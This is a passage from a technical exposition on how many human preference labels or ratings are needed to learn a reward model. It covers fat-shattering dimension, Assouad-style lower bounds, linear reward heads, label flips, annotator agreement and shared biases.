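The second term is always less than ¼, so the value is at least ¾ if b_j is 1 and below ¼ if b_j is 0. Taking one input from each group shows that the dimension is d at every scale up to ¼. But the second term also encodes all the bits.

If d = 3 and the bits are 1, 0 and 1, the value in group 1 is 0.15625. Multiplying by 8 gives 1.25, or 1 + 0/2 + 1/4, so a single exact value determines the whole function. Since d can be arbitrarily large, no lower bound that grows with the fat-shattering dimension can hold for exact values in general.

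Noise destroys the code because, with d = 1,000, the last bit changes the value by only 2^(−1002), and nobody rates responses that precisely. Even if people are perfectly consistent, rounding alone rules out the code. On a five-point scale, m ratings of given responses have at most 5^m possible outcomes, so we can replace 2^m with 5^m in Kearns and Schapire's counting argument. For d = 1,000, this gives a minimum of 78 ratings. This minimum holds however people turn their opinions into ratings, and whether or not the class is convex.

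For decades it was not known which dimension governs learning from exact values. Simon's *Bounds on the number of examples needed for learning functions* proves lower bounds by finding a hard yes-or-no problem inside every non-trivial class of real-valued functions. These bounds use a scaled version of the Natarajan dimension. It is the largest number of inputs for which we can name two values at each, at least 2γ apart, and find functions in the class that take *exactly* these values in every combination. The class with the encoded bits fails this test, because changing one bit changes the value everywhere.

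A class is learnable from exact values only if this scaled Natarajan dimension is finite at every scale. A finite fat-shattering dimension at every scale is sufficient but, as the encoded bits show, not necessary. Attias and colleagues define a new dimension that is finite at every scale exactly when the class is learnable from exact values. It is based on the one-inclusion graph, which links functions that agree on all but one point of a sample, and it reflects how well a method can predict the value at one point from the values at all the others. Attias and colleagues conjecture that a finite scaled Natarajan dimension at every scale is not sufficient.

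These distinctions disappear for a convex class. By the lemma, any set that the class γ-shatters also passes Simon's test, with the two values r_i + γ and r_i − γ. The scaled Natarajan dimension and the fat-shattering dimension are then equal at every scale, so a finite fat-shattering dimension is necessary even without noise. Noise still affects the number of examples, because it takes repeated noisy ratings to estimate a value that one exact rating would give.

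*Prediction, Learning, Uniform Convergence, and Scale-sensitive Dimensions* (Bartlett and Long, 2023) gives a matching upper bound for exact values between 0 and 1. After m − 1 examples, some method predicts the next value with an expected error of at most d/m + γ, where d is a version of fat(γ) in which all inputs share one threshold, so it is never larger than fat(γ). If d = 1,000, about 100,000 exact values are enough to bring the expected error down to γ + 0.01.

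The theorem first appeared in 1998 with a faulty proof, which the 2023 version corrects. The original method found each value by binary search, testing first whether it was above ½, then whether it was above ¼ or ¾, and so on. The later thresholds depended on the data, but the error bound for each test held only for thresholds fixed in advance. The new method tests all the thresholds on a fine grid at once and counts the positive results, which also improves the constant.

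### When no function in the class is right

All of these lower bounds assume that the true function belongs to the class. In agnostic learning, a method only has to come close to the best function in the class, whatever the data look like. The fat-shattering dimension governs this case even when the labels have no noise. *Logical perspectives on learning statistical objects* includes a table that lists the fat-shattering dimension for agnostic learning and the one-inclusion-graph dimension for exact values.

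The same 2025 paper also shows that if a class of fixed objects is agnostically learnable, the corresponding class of random objects is too. This does not always hold for learning from exact values.

The encoded bits don't help here, because the labels no longer have to be values of a function in the class. Suppose a class of functions with values between 0 and 1 γ-shatters a very large set of inputs, and a fair coin toss determines whether each input is labelled 1 or 0. Any prediction on an unseen input has an expected absolute error of ½. The function in the class that matches the coin tosses has an error of at most 1 − r_i − γ where the label is 1 and at most r_i − γ where it is 0, which averages to at most ½ − γ. If the sample covers only a tiny share of the inputs, the method's average error therefore exceeds the best function's by nearly γ.

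If the dimension is infinite at scale γ, no number of examples can guarantee an excess error below γ. The converse took longer to prove. Alon and colleagues showed that learning is possible if the dimension is finite at a scale many times finer than the target accuracy. Bartlett and Long narrowed the gap between the necessary and sufficient scales to a factor of 2, and Long closed it in 2001.

Constant factors in the scale can matter a great deal. Bartlett and Long's bound for agnostic learning to within ε of the best function is of order

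(1/ε²) · (fat(ε/5) · log²(1/ε) + log(1/δ)),

whereas the earlier results led to a bound with fat(ε/192). For linear rewards with enough features, the dimension grows as 1/γ², so this change alone reduces it by a factor of about 1,500. Bartlett and Long also show that the dimension, in its shared-threshold version, can decrease with γ in any way at all. Measuring at a slightly wrong scale can therefore change the result by any amount.

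Long's theorem links learning to accuracy γ with having a finite dimension at every scale above γ. It shows that order d/ε³ examples are enough, where d is the dimension and ε is the error allowed on top of γ. Aiyer and colleagues reduce this to order d/ε², up to logarithmic factors, which is 100 times smaller when ε = 0.01. They also prove that the dimension is finite at every scale above γ exactly when the class has uniform convergence at scale 2γ, meaning that with enough examples, the sample averages of all functions in the class are simultaneously within about 2γ of their true averages.

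These theorems measure absolute error, which suits ratings but not preference labels. If annotators choose y 73% of the time, predicting 0.73 gives an expected absolute error of 0.39, while predicting 1 gives only 0.27. A method that minimises absolute error would therefore round every prediction to 0 or 1. Squared error doesn't have this problem, since the true probability minimises its expected value.

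Alon and colleagues show that a class of probabilistic concepts is learnable in squared error from random yes-or-no labels exactly when its dimension is finite at every scale. This answered a question that Kearns and Schapire had left open. If the dimension is infinite at scale γ, no number of labels can guarantee an excess squared error below γ²/8. For γ = 0.025 in probability, this is a root-mean-square error of about 0.9 percentage points when the true function is in the class. Their definition of learnability covers only methods that return a function in the class.

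### Matching the theorem to the feedback

| Feedback | Class to measure | What the dimension implies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | Preference probabilities | At least about 0.18d labels | Kearns and Schapire |
| Preference labels, convex reward class | Reward differences | On the order of d/γ² labels | The lemma |
| Preference labels, true function perhaps outside the class | Preference probabilities | Learnable only if finite at every scale | Alon and colleagues |
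| Ratings with noise | Rewards | Learnable only if finite at every scale | Bartlett, Long and Williamson |
| Ratings, true function perhaps outside the class | Rewards | Best achievable accuracy | Aiyer and colleagues |
| Exact values | Rewards | No lower bound in general | Attias and colleagues |

The results about finite dimensions can't give a label count for a typical reward model. A linear head with 4,096 features has a dimension of at most 4,096 at every scale, so these theorems establish only that some finite number of labels is enough. A developer who wants a specific number has to use the first or second row.

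The second row is the better choice whenever the reward class is convex or contains a convex class with a large dimension. Its bound depends on annotators being unsure about pairs with close rewards. If everyone always chose the response with the higher reward, however small the difference, one label would settle the order of a pair, and the factor 1/γ² would no longer follow from this argument. The first row does not need this uncertainty, because a preference label carries at most one bit. For ratings, noise or rounding has to impose a similar limit unless the class is convex. Without that limit, a single rating could be enough to identify a function in a nonconvex class, and the fat-shattering dimension of the class would not be a valid lower bound.

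## Calculating the minimum number of labels

Suppose a developer wants reward differences that are accurate to within ε logits on average. If the reward class is convex and the labels are independent and follow the Bradley–Terry model, every method needs at least

n = d/(4ε²)

labels, where d is the fat-shattering dimension of the difference class at γ = 2ε.

The formula does not come from a published source, but each step of its proof is standard. *Off-policy estimation of linear functionals* (Mou, Wainwright and Bartlett, 2022) proves a fat-shattering lower bound for convex classes using similar techniques. Its bound is for estimating a single number, such as the average effect of a treatment, instead of a whole function. The paper shows that knowing the class hardly helps when there are fewer observations than a fixed fraction of the class's fat-shattering dimension.

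### Many yes-or-no questions

The proof uses Assouad's method, which breaks an estimation problem into separate yes-or-no questions and adds up the errors. It starts with d comparisons that the difference class γ-shatters, with thresholds r₁, …, r_d. Each label concerns one of these comparisons, drawn uniformly at random. Because the class is convex, for every pattern of signs it contains a function whose value at comparison i is exactly r_i + γ or r_i − γ, depending on the ith sign. The proof chooses each sign by a fair coin toss. Learning the function's values at these comparisons then means estimating d quantities, each with two possible values.

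Consider comparison i and fix the signs of all the others. Whatever estimate the method returns, its distances from r_i + γ and r_i − γ add up to at least 2γ. A dataset that is equally likely under both signs therefore forces an average error of at least γ. A dataset that can occur under only one sign forces no error, since it reveals the answer. Averaging over all datasets gives an expected error on comparison i of at least

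γ(1 − TV).

TV is the total variation distance between the dataset's two distributions, one for each sign. It is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under the two distributions, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

### How much one label reveals

The total variation distance is awkward to calculate for a large dataset. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is easier because the divergences of independent labels add up. This divergence is the average of log(p/q) over outcomes drawn from the first distribution, where p and q are the outcome's probabilities under the first and second distributions.

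With r_i = 0 and γ = 0.2, annotators choose y 55% of the time under one sign and 45% under the other. The divergence of one label is

0.55 · log(0.55/0.45) + 0.45 · log(0.45/0.55) ≈ 0.02.

The divergence is at most γ²/2, whatever the threshold r_i. If one reward difference stays at r_i + γ and the other moves from there to r_i − γ, the divergence starts at zero with zero slope, and its second derivative is the slope of σ, which is at most 1/4. The two differences end up 2γ apart, so the divergence is at most ½ × ¼ × (2γ)² = γ²/2.

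Of the n labels, only n/d on average concern comparison i. The others have the same distribution under both signs and add nothing, so the divergence for the whole dataset is at most (n/d) · γ²/2. Pinsker's inequality says that TV is at most the square root of half the divergence, which is (γ/2)√(n/d). The same limit holds for every comparison, so

mean error ≥ γ(1 − (γ/2)√(n/d)).

This is an average over the coin tosses, so the method's error is at least this large for some reward function in the class. With no labels, the bound is γ, which is the error of a method that always predicts r_i.

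Setting γ = 2ε makes the right-hand side 2ε(1 − ε√(n/d)). This is at most ε only if n ≥ d/(4ε²), which proves the formula. Since γ = 2ε, the bound equals d/γ², so the constant missing from the earlier estimate of order d/γ² is 1.

The bound is close to the number of labels needed in the hard case used to prove it. With d = 625 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 15,625 labels, or 25 per comparison. A method that is given the two possible values and picks the one the majority favors would need about 45 votes per comparison to reduce its mean error to 0.1. The difference comes from Pinsker's inequality, which overstates how well 25 votes separate 55% from 45%.

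The formula limits the expected error, whereas sample complexity usually refers to an error that stays within ε with probability 1 − δ. To convert, restrict every estimate to the range from r_i − γ to r_i + γ, which can only reduce its error. When the guarantee fails, the error is then at most 2γ = 4ε, and the expected error is at most ε(1 + 3δ). The bound becomes

n ≥ (1 − 3δ)² · d/(4ε²).

With δ = 0.05, this lowers 15,625 to about 11,300.

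### A linear head with 4,096 features

For a linear head with p features, let B be the maximum length of the weight vector and L the maximum length of the difference between the feature vectors of two compared responses. The largest reward difference the head can produce is S = BL, in logits. If differences of length L can point in every direction, the difference class has fat-shattering dimension min(p, ⌊(S/γ)²⌋) at scale γ, which is about min(p, (S/2ε)²) when γ = 2ε. The table applies this formula to p = 4,096.

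| S (logits) | Tolerance ε | Dimension at γ = 2ε | Labels per shattered comparison | Minimum labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 625 | 25 | 15,625 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 2,500 | 100 | 250,000 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 4,096 | 25 | 102,400 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 4,096 | 100 | 409,600 |

For S = 5, the limit on the weights determines the dimension, and the bound is S²/(16ε⁴). Halving the tolerance ε multiplies the bound by 16. The dimension quadruples because the head can produce four times as many unrelated preferences at half the size, and each preference takes four times as many labels to detect.

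For S = 20 and ε = 0.1 or less, the dimension is capped at the head's number of features, p = 4,096. The bound is then p/(4ε²), so halving the tolerance only quadruples it. The cap is also why raising S from 5 to 20 multiplies the bound by 16 at ε = 0.5 but by only 1.6 at ε = 0.05.

The switch happens at ε = S/(2√p). For S = 5 this is about 0.039, where the bound is about 671,000 labels. At any coarser tolerance, doubling the number of features would leave the bound for S = 5 unchanged. Halving S to 2.5 would lower the bound at ε = 0.1 from 15,625 labels to about 3,900.

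Setting γ = 2ε gives the largest bound when the dimension is fixed. When the dimension grows as 1/γ², a slightly smaller γ gives a larger bound. With S = 5 and ε = 0.1, for example, γ = 0.15 raises the dimension to 1,111 and the bound to about 21,900. The table uses γ = 2ε throughout, so its entries for this case are valid but about 30% lower than the same proof allows.

### How close existing methods come

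Suppose a developer has 4,096 comparisons with unrelated reward differences close to zero, and estimates each difference from its own votes. After v votes, the standard deviation of each estimate is 2/√v logits, and the mean absolute error is about 0.8 times that. Reducing the mean absolute error to 0.1 logits therefore takes about 255 votes per comparison, or just over a million in total. This very simple method needs only about ten times as many votes as the lower bound of 102,400.

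Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse linear rewards on fixed features more generally. They show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, maximum likelihood has a root-mean-square error on the labelled pairs of at most

C · √((p + log(1/δ))/n).

Reaching an error of ε therefore takes on the order of p/ε² labels, which matches the rows where the number of features determines the dimension. Asking annotators to rank K responses instead of two gives the same rate. Fitting the whole ranking is then more efficient than splitting it into pairs, but only by a constant factor.

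Zhu and colleagues also study how much true reward is lost when a policy picks the response with the highest score. With a pessimistic method, which lowers the scores of responses that the data cover poorly, the loss shrinks at the rate √((p + log(1/δ))/n), which no method can improve on. With plain maximum likelihood, the average loss can be at least 0.1 however many labels there are. A developer who has enough labels to meet the lower bound for mean error may therefore still have too few, or the wrong ones, for choosing responses.

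The constant C depends heavily on S. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an upper bound with explicit constants. If the labelled pairs cover all p feature directions, the root-mean-square error for linear rewards is at most

(1/ζ) · √((p + 2√(p·log(2/δ)) + 2·log(2/δ))/n),

where ζ is the smallest slope of σ over the allowed reward differences. This removes a regularisation term from the bound of Zhu and colleagues that did not shrink as n grew.

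For p = 4,096, δ = 0.05 and a tolerance small enough for all the features to count, the upper bound is about 110 times the lower bound, p/(4ε²), when S = 1. When S = 5, the ratio is about 96,000, because ζ falls from 0.197 to 0.0066 and the upper bound grows as 1/ζ². *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) has the same kind of factor in its bound on the number of human labels needed to find a near-optimal policy. That bound also grows with the square of the number of features.

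Part of this growth with S reflects a real increase in the number of labels needed. The table's hard case puts every threshold at zero, where labels are most informative, but S = 20 allows a harder case. In it, all the comparisons share one feature that contributes 5 logits, and each has its own feature that adds or subtracts 0.2 logits. These 4,095 comparisons fit within the limit on the weights. Annotators choose y about 99.5% or 99.2% of the time, depending on that sign, and the divergence per label is at most 0.00065 instead of 0.02. For ε = 0.1, the same proof gives a minimum of about 3.2 million labels instead of 102,400.

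This case can justify only one factor of 1/ζ. By standard large-sample theory, the mean squared error of maximum likelihood is at most p/(ζn) once n is large enough, so the second factor probably comes from the technique used to prove the upper bounds. The table leaves out the harder case because that much precision on lopsided pairs barely changes the predicted preferences.

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) gives an earlier lower bound of the same form but with a much smaller constant. For k items with unrelated rewards and Bradley–Terry labels, it shows that the best achievable mean squared error on the labelled pairs is between 0.001k/n and 1.37k/(ζ²n). Assouad's method with γ = √(d/n) gives a mean error of at least ½√(d/n), and so a mean squared error of at least d/(4n). Since k items allow k − 1 shattered comparisons, this second bound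 is about 250 times as large as 0.001k/n.

The small constant in their bound comes from Fano's inequality, which treats learning the reward function as a single choice among many candidates. The proof constructs a large set of reward functions that are far apart but produce similar labels, then limits the probability of identifying the right one. But their bound holds for every connected comparison graph once n is large enough, while the version here uses a set of comparisons that the class shatters.

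For S = 5, the table's 1/ε⁴ scaling also agrees with known upper bounds. For linear rewards with limited weights, Pukdee and colleagues' theorem on pairwise comparison data bounds the mean squared error after n labels by a constant multiple of 1/√n, regardless of the number of features. Reaching a root-mean-square error of ε therefore takes at most on the order of 1/ε⁴ labels.

### When few features matter

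The proof can also give the smaller bound for sparse rewards, where only k of the p weights are nonzero. This class isn't convex, because the average of two sparse weight vectors can have 2k nonzero weights. But the proof needs convexity only to get functions that take the exact values r_i ± γ. Mou and colleagues show that sparse linear functions can take these values, with every combination of signs, at about k·log(ep/k) points.

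With 4,096 features of which 40 matter, k·log(ep/k) is about 225. Ignoring constants, the minimum for ε = 0.1 falls from 102,400 labels to about 5,600. This result has the same order as the lower bound of Yao and colleagues, which holds only above a certain sample size. The sample size condition ensures that the hard cases fit within the limit on the weights. The choice between p and (S/2ε)² serves the same purpose in the calculation for all 4,096 features.

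The method that Yao and colleagues use to match their lower bound is impractical because it fits a separate model to every set of k features, and there are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 features from 4,096. They analyse a practical alternative that penalises the sum of the absolute weights. Its squared error is of order k·log(p)/n if the features are sufficiently varied, which is nearly optimal. Without that condition, their guarantee is only of order √(k·log(p)/n), so the number of labels again grows as 1/ε⁴.

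### Comparisons against ratings

The same proof works for scalar ratings if each rating equals the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, measured in logits. Now d is the dimension of the reward class, and ε is the mean error in the rewards themselves. Two normal distributions with means 2γ apart have a divergence of 2γ²/s², so the bound at γ = 2ε becomes

n ≥ d·s²/(4γ²) = d·s²/(16ε²).

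For d = 625 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 3,900 ratings if s = 1 and 15,625 if s = 2. The second figure equals the bound for comparisons. So near a tie, one comparison gives as much information about a reward difference as one rating with a noise of 2 logits gives about a reward.

But estimating a reward difference takes two ratings, one for each response. With two responses and the budget split evenly between them, ratings are more accurate than comparisons only when s is below 1 logit. With many responses, the break-even point rises to √2 ≈ 1.4, because each rating helps to estimate the difference from every other response. In the earlier example with 9 nearly equal responses, 3,200 comparisons spread over all pairs gave a typical error of 0.10 logits. The same number of ratings gives an error of 0.075 if s = 1 and 0.15 if s = 2.

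To use these figures, a developer has to convert the noise in ratings to logits. Suppose one point on a five-point scale corresponds to 2 logits, and repeated ratings of the same response have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Then s = 1.4 logits, and the two methods are about equally good.

Ratings have a clearer advantage over comparisons when the responses differ greatly in quality. At a difference of 3 logits, one comparison gives only as much information as a direct measurement of the difference with a noise of 4.7 logits. At a difference of 5 logits, the equivalent noise is 12 logits. A rating with constant noise stays equally informative at these differences, unless a response's quality falls beyond the top or bottom of the rating scale.

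Comparisons work better than ratings when annotators use the rating scale differently. If one annotator rates everything a point higher than another, the extra point adds noise to the ratings but cancels in a comparison. A developer can get the same benefit from ratings by having one person rate both responses and subtracting one rating from the other.

Published theory has not settled the break-even point between comparisons and ratings. The explicit constants in the 2014 paper by Shah and colleagues are too loose to locate it. The paper uses the Thurstone model, which replaces σ with the normal distribution function. Even in the best case, its bounds prove that comparisons are better only if the noise variance of ratings is more than 80 times that of comparisons. They prove that ratings are better only if that ratio is below 1/5,000.

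Shah and colleagues' 2015 experiments with paid workers are more informative. For three tasks, they repeatedly drew five workers who had given ratings and five who had made comparisons, and fitted a model to each group's answers. Comparisons gave about half the squared error of ratings for distances between cities (0.168 against 0.330) and a slightly lower error for the pitch of sounds. Ratings were marginally better for counting spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358), where the two kinds of judgement were almost equally noisy. Comparisons gave a more accurate ordering of the items in all three tasks.

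### A bound that assumes noiseless answers

Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, claim that scores have a much larger advantage. They have a language model solve each of N problems with K different strategies, and another language model score every solution from 0 to 1. They state that learning from randomly chosen comparisons takes at least on the order of

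N·K²·log K + d/ε²

labels, where d is the VC dimension of the reward class and ε is the allowed loss of expected utility. With scores, they need at most on the order of NK + d/ε². When the terms with N dominate, scores are better by a factor of K·log K, which they put at about 24 for K = 8.

The term N·K²·log K is the number of random draws needed to see every pair of solutions at least once. For K = 8 there are 28 pairs, and seeing all of them takes about 110 draws per problem on average. This is more than necessary, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. Only the 7 pairs of neighbours in the ranking can't be inferred, and seeing those takes about 73 draws. The order K²·log K is therefore right for recovering every ranking exactly from random pairs. (As the paper notes, choosing pairs adaptively lowers it to K·log K.)

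The stated goal, however, is a reward function whose expected utility is within ε of the best, and such a function can rank solutions of nearly equal quality in the wrong order. N·K²·log K also doesn't depend on the reward class. If the class contains just one function, a developer needs no labels, but the formula still gives a large number. It could apply only to a class in which the ranking on one problem gives no information about the ranking on another.

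The assumptions about noise are also inconsistent. The proof assumes that each comparison correctly identifies the better solution. But when labels are perfect and the true function is in the class, the standard lower bound is of order d/ε, while the d/ε² bound applies to noisy labels. The paper's training method assumes the Bradley–Terry model with utilities between 0 and 1. Under that model, even the largest possible difference in utility, 1 logit, would produce a correct label only 73% of the time.

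Assouad's method gives a bound for the same setting with noise. The experiments use 450 problems with 8 solutions each. If the rewards can take any values from 0 to 1, the difference class shatters 7 comparisons per problem at γ = 0.2, or 3,150 in all. Reaching a mean error of 0.1 therefore requires at least 78,750 comparisons. For scores with noise s, the reward class shatters all 3,600 solutions, and the bound is 22,500·s² scores.

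The ratio of these two bounds is 3.5/s², and it approaches 4/s² only when K is very large. Any advantage of scores therefore depends on how noisy they are, and hardly at all on the number of candidates. The scores in the paper contain some noise, since their correlation with the measured quality of the solutions is 0.85. The experiments also do not test the factor of 24, since the training set has 5,830 of the 12,600 possible pairs, a reduction by a factor of 2.16.

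## Correcting for mistaken and inconsistent labels

The formula n = d/(4ε²) assumes that annotators disagree exactly as often as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Real annotators also misread responses, click the wrong button and share biases, such as a preference for long answers. Random mistakes multiply the minimum number of labels by a factor that a developer can calculate. Shared biases are worse because they cause errors that collecting more labels cannot remove.

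The bound needs no correction for disagreement that the Bradley–Terry model already predicts. If one response is 1 logit better than another, 27% of labels favour the worse one even when nobody makes a mistake. A developer who treated those 27% as mistakes would count the same randomness twice and overstate the bound nearly fivefold.

### Random mistakes

Suppose each label is accidentally reversed with probability η, regardless of the pair or which response the annotator meant to choose. The chance that the label favours y is then η + (1 − 2η)·σ(Δ). Each preference's distance from 50% shrinks to 1 − 2η times its original size, so with η = 0.1, a 55% preference becomes 54%.

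The proof of the formula uses the fact that one label has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most γ²/2. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, give the result needed here: random flips multiply the divergence between any two label distributions by at most (1 − 2η)². With this smaller limit, the same proof gives

n = d / (4ε²(1 − 2η)²).

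The table applies it to the linear head with S = 5 logits and ε = 0.1.

| Flip probability η | Factor | Minimum labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15,625 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 24,400 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 43,400 |
| 0.3 | 6.3 | 97,700 |

A single η is a simplification. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a training method in which the flip probability depends on the responses' length and predictability and on the reward margin. If the flip rate varies between pairs, the proof still works with the average rate over the shattered comparisons. If it varies between annotators and the developer knows who gave each label, the bound is lower. For example, when half the annotators never flip a label and the other half flip 40% of theirs, the factor is 1.9, compared with 2.8 if the labels are anonymous.

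Flips remove the largest share of a label's information when one response is much better than the other. With η = 0.1, a label keeps 64% of its information about the size of Δ when the responses are nearly tied, 24% when they differ by 3 logits, and less than 5% when they differ by 5. The loss is so large at 5 logits because genuine votes for the worse response make up only 0.7% of labels, and accidental ones far outnumber them.

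A developer who ignores the flips will also underestimate reward differences. With η = 0.1, a true difference of 1 logit looks like 0.78, and one of 5 logits looks like 2.1. If η is known, the developer can correct for this by replacing each label c with (c − η)/(1 − 2η). For η = 0.1, labels of 0 and 1 become −0.125 and 1.125, and the expected value of the corrected label is again σ(Δ). Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) study this correction for linear rewards in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*. In their bound, the part of the error that shrinks with more labels is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2η), so the number of labels needed is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2η)², as in the lower bound.

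*Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) studies annotators who deliberately reverse some of their answers at random, so that nobody can be sure what they really chose. Because the flips are deliberate, η is known. The paper proves a lower bound for any method that gives annotators this kind of protection. Written in terms of η, the bound multiplies the squared error by a constant times 1 + η²/(1 − 2η)², which is always within a factor of 5 of 1/(1 − 2η)². The paper also finds that building the flips into the likelihood is less reliable than correcting the labels. Its guarantee for maximum likelihood requires η to be below σ(−S), which is 0.7% for S = 5.

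### What agreement rates reveal about mistakes

For accidental flips, the developer has to estimate η, and the obvious evidence is how often two annotators agree. Suppose first that every pair has a clear right answer, so that only accidents cause disagreement. Two annotators agree if neither slips or both do, which has probability

a = (1 − η)² + η².

Therefore 2a − 1 = (1 − 2η)², and the factor is 1/(2a − 1). If annotators agree 73% of the time, η is 0.16 and the factor is about 2.2.

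When some pairs are close, Bradley–Terry randomness also lowers agreement, and 2a − 1 becomes (1 − 2η)² times the average of (2σ(Δ) − 1)². Annotators who make no mistakes would also agree 73% of the time on pairs whose two responses differ in reward by 1.65 logits, so an agreement rate gives only an upper limit on η. At 73% agreement, the factor is between 1 and 2.2, and a developer with no other evidence should use 1 to avoid overstating the bound.

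Published agreement rates vary with the task. In *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data automatically, human agreement approached 80% on 300 samples. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a rarer measurement, of how often people repeat their own judgements. Participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, and one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten participants repeated their judgements three days later and chose the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Differences in taste between people cannot explain this inconsistency. However, the standard error is at least 5 percentage points, and a change to "about the same" counted as inconsistent.

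| Judgement | Agreement | Highest possible η | Highest possible factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| More persuasive argument (*STATe-of-Thoughts*) | 56% | 0.33 | 8.3 |
| Same person, three days later (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 68% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Responses in a generated dataset (*TaP*) | about 80% | 0.11 | 1.7 |

These ceilings hold only if annotators make their mistakes independently. If two people misread a response in the same way, they agree and the mistake stays hidden.

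Many papers report agreement as Cohen's κ, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and rescales the result so that perfect agreement is 1. When annotators choose between two responses and each position wins half the time, κ equals 2a − 1, where a is the raw agreement rate, so the highest possible factor is 1/κ. If one answer dominates, κ can be near zero even when raw agreement is high. In a check of benchmark materials for *PairPref* (2026), two annotators gave the same answer 97.75% of the time, but κ was −0.010 because the agreement expected by chance was 97.77%.

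Results for graded answers can't be converted to η. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about 25% of items. Because they had more than two options, we can't infer much from this figure about how often they would reverse a binary choice. The weighted κ that many datasets report can't be converted either, because it penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

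Filtering makes published agreement figures look better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* collected three to five judgements per comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped comparisons where even those were far apart. Weighted κ on the remaining 40,476 samples was 0.890. If five people answered a binary question by tossing coins, at least three would always give the same answer, so keeping the three most similar answers would produce perfect agreement from random answers. HelpSteer3's six-grade scale weakens this effect but does not remove it.

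In *HelpSteer2* (2024), κ for the helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 when the developers removed outlying annotations and unreliable annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found a weighted κ of only 0.268 in another human-labelled dataset, MultiPref. In *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students reached 0.701 on a similar measure, Krippendorff's α. However, they had a written criterion for each comparison, and the developers removed 15% of samples for lack of consensus.

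Filtering also changes what the labels mean. If a developer keeps only pairs on which three independent annotators agree, the odds of each remaining label are the cube of the original odds, so a reward difference of 1 logit looks like 3 logits. Filtering removes near-ties most often, and these pairs make up the lower bound's hard case. The developer has also collected at least three judgements for each surviving label, and the bound is on the number of judgements.

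### Errors that annotators share

Suppose that annotators add 0.2 logits to a response for every 100 extra words, although length has no real value. The labels then follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, but for the wrong reward. If the two responses in a pair differ by 150 words on average, and the reward class can represent a preference for length, the fitted reward differences approach values that are wrong by 0.3 logits on average. With 25 votes per pair, random error of about 0.4 logits obscures this bias. With 2,500 votes, the random error falls to 0.04 logits, and nearly all the remaining error is bias. No number of these labels can reduce the error to a tolerance of ε = 0.1.

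A developer can remove the bias only if they know its size. The labels fit equally well whether people are biased towards length or longer answers really are better. A developer who knows only that the bias lies between 0 and 0.2 logits per 100 words can subtract half the maximum. This leaves an average error of up to 0.15 logits, and no method can guarantee a smaller error from these labels. To do better, the developer needs other evidence, such as comparisons in which experts first edit both responses to the same length.

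A shared bias makes annotators agree more, so agreement rates don't reveal it. Annotators' written reasons may not reveal it either. In the comparisons that Wang and colleagues collected, annotators mentioned style in 5.9% of their reasons and agreement with the user's views or wording in 1.4%, although earlier research had found that both substantially influence judgements. Wang and colleagues attribute these low percentages to their instructions, which told annotators to focus on substance. But style can also sway people without their noticing, and written reasons can't distinguish between the two explanations.

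A few systematically altered labels can do more harm than many random flips. If a pair's true difference is either +0.1 or −0.1 logits, y wins 52.5% or 47.5% of the votes. Someone who changes 2.5% of the labels can make both cases look like an even split, so any estimate will be wrong by at least 0.1 logits in one of them. If the same 2.5% of labels flip at random, the minimum number of labels needed rises by only 11%.

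Zhou and colleagues analyse this threat for linear rewards, with an adversary who inspects the data and then changes at most a fraction α of the labels. Their error bound contains a term that depends on α and doesn't shrink as the number of labels grows. This term is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η) if annotators flip some answers for privacy before the adversary acts rather than after, because correcting for the flips also magnifies the adversary's changes.

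### When the choice curve is not logistic

The curve σ is an assumption. Under the more general random utility model, a person adds independent random noise to the reward of each response and picks the response with the higher total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution with variance π²/6 ≈ 1.64, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. Normal noise gives the Thurstone model.

*Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* shows that a method can rank a fixed set of items without knowing which distribution is right. The noise must be log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density curves downwards, as it does for the normal and Gumbel distributions. The method also needs an upper limit V on the variance. Two items whose utilities differ by ε then produce a preference of at least

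½ + ½·min(2/3, ε/√(6V)).

For V = π²/6 and a difference of 0.1 logits, this is 51.6%, compared with 52.5% under Bradley–Terry. The method needs on the order of V/ε² rankings, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the paper's lower bound.

The paper also covers the case where people see three or more items and name only the best. The minimum is then of order V/(P·ε²), where P is the probability that the least popular item wins. If that item wins 1% of the time, dividing by P multiplies the minimum by 100, because the method has to learn about weak items from their rare wins. But the guarantee covers only the order of items more than ε apart, and it treats the items as unrelated, so it doesn't replace a bound for a reward class.

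Changing the curve has little effect on the lower bound for near-ties. Replacing the Gumbel noise with normal noise of the same variance reduces the information in each near-tie label, so the minimum number of labels rises by about 29%. The size of large differences depends much more on the curve. The table compares the logistic curve with a normal curve that has the same slope at zero.

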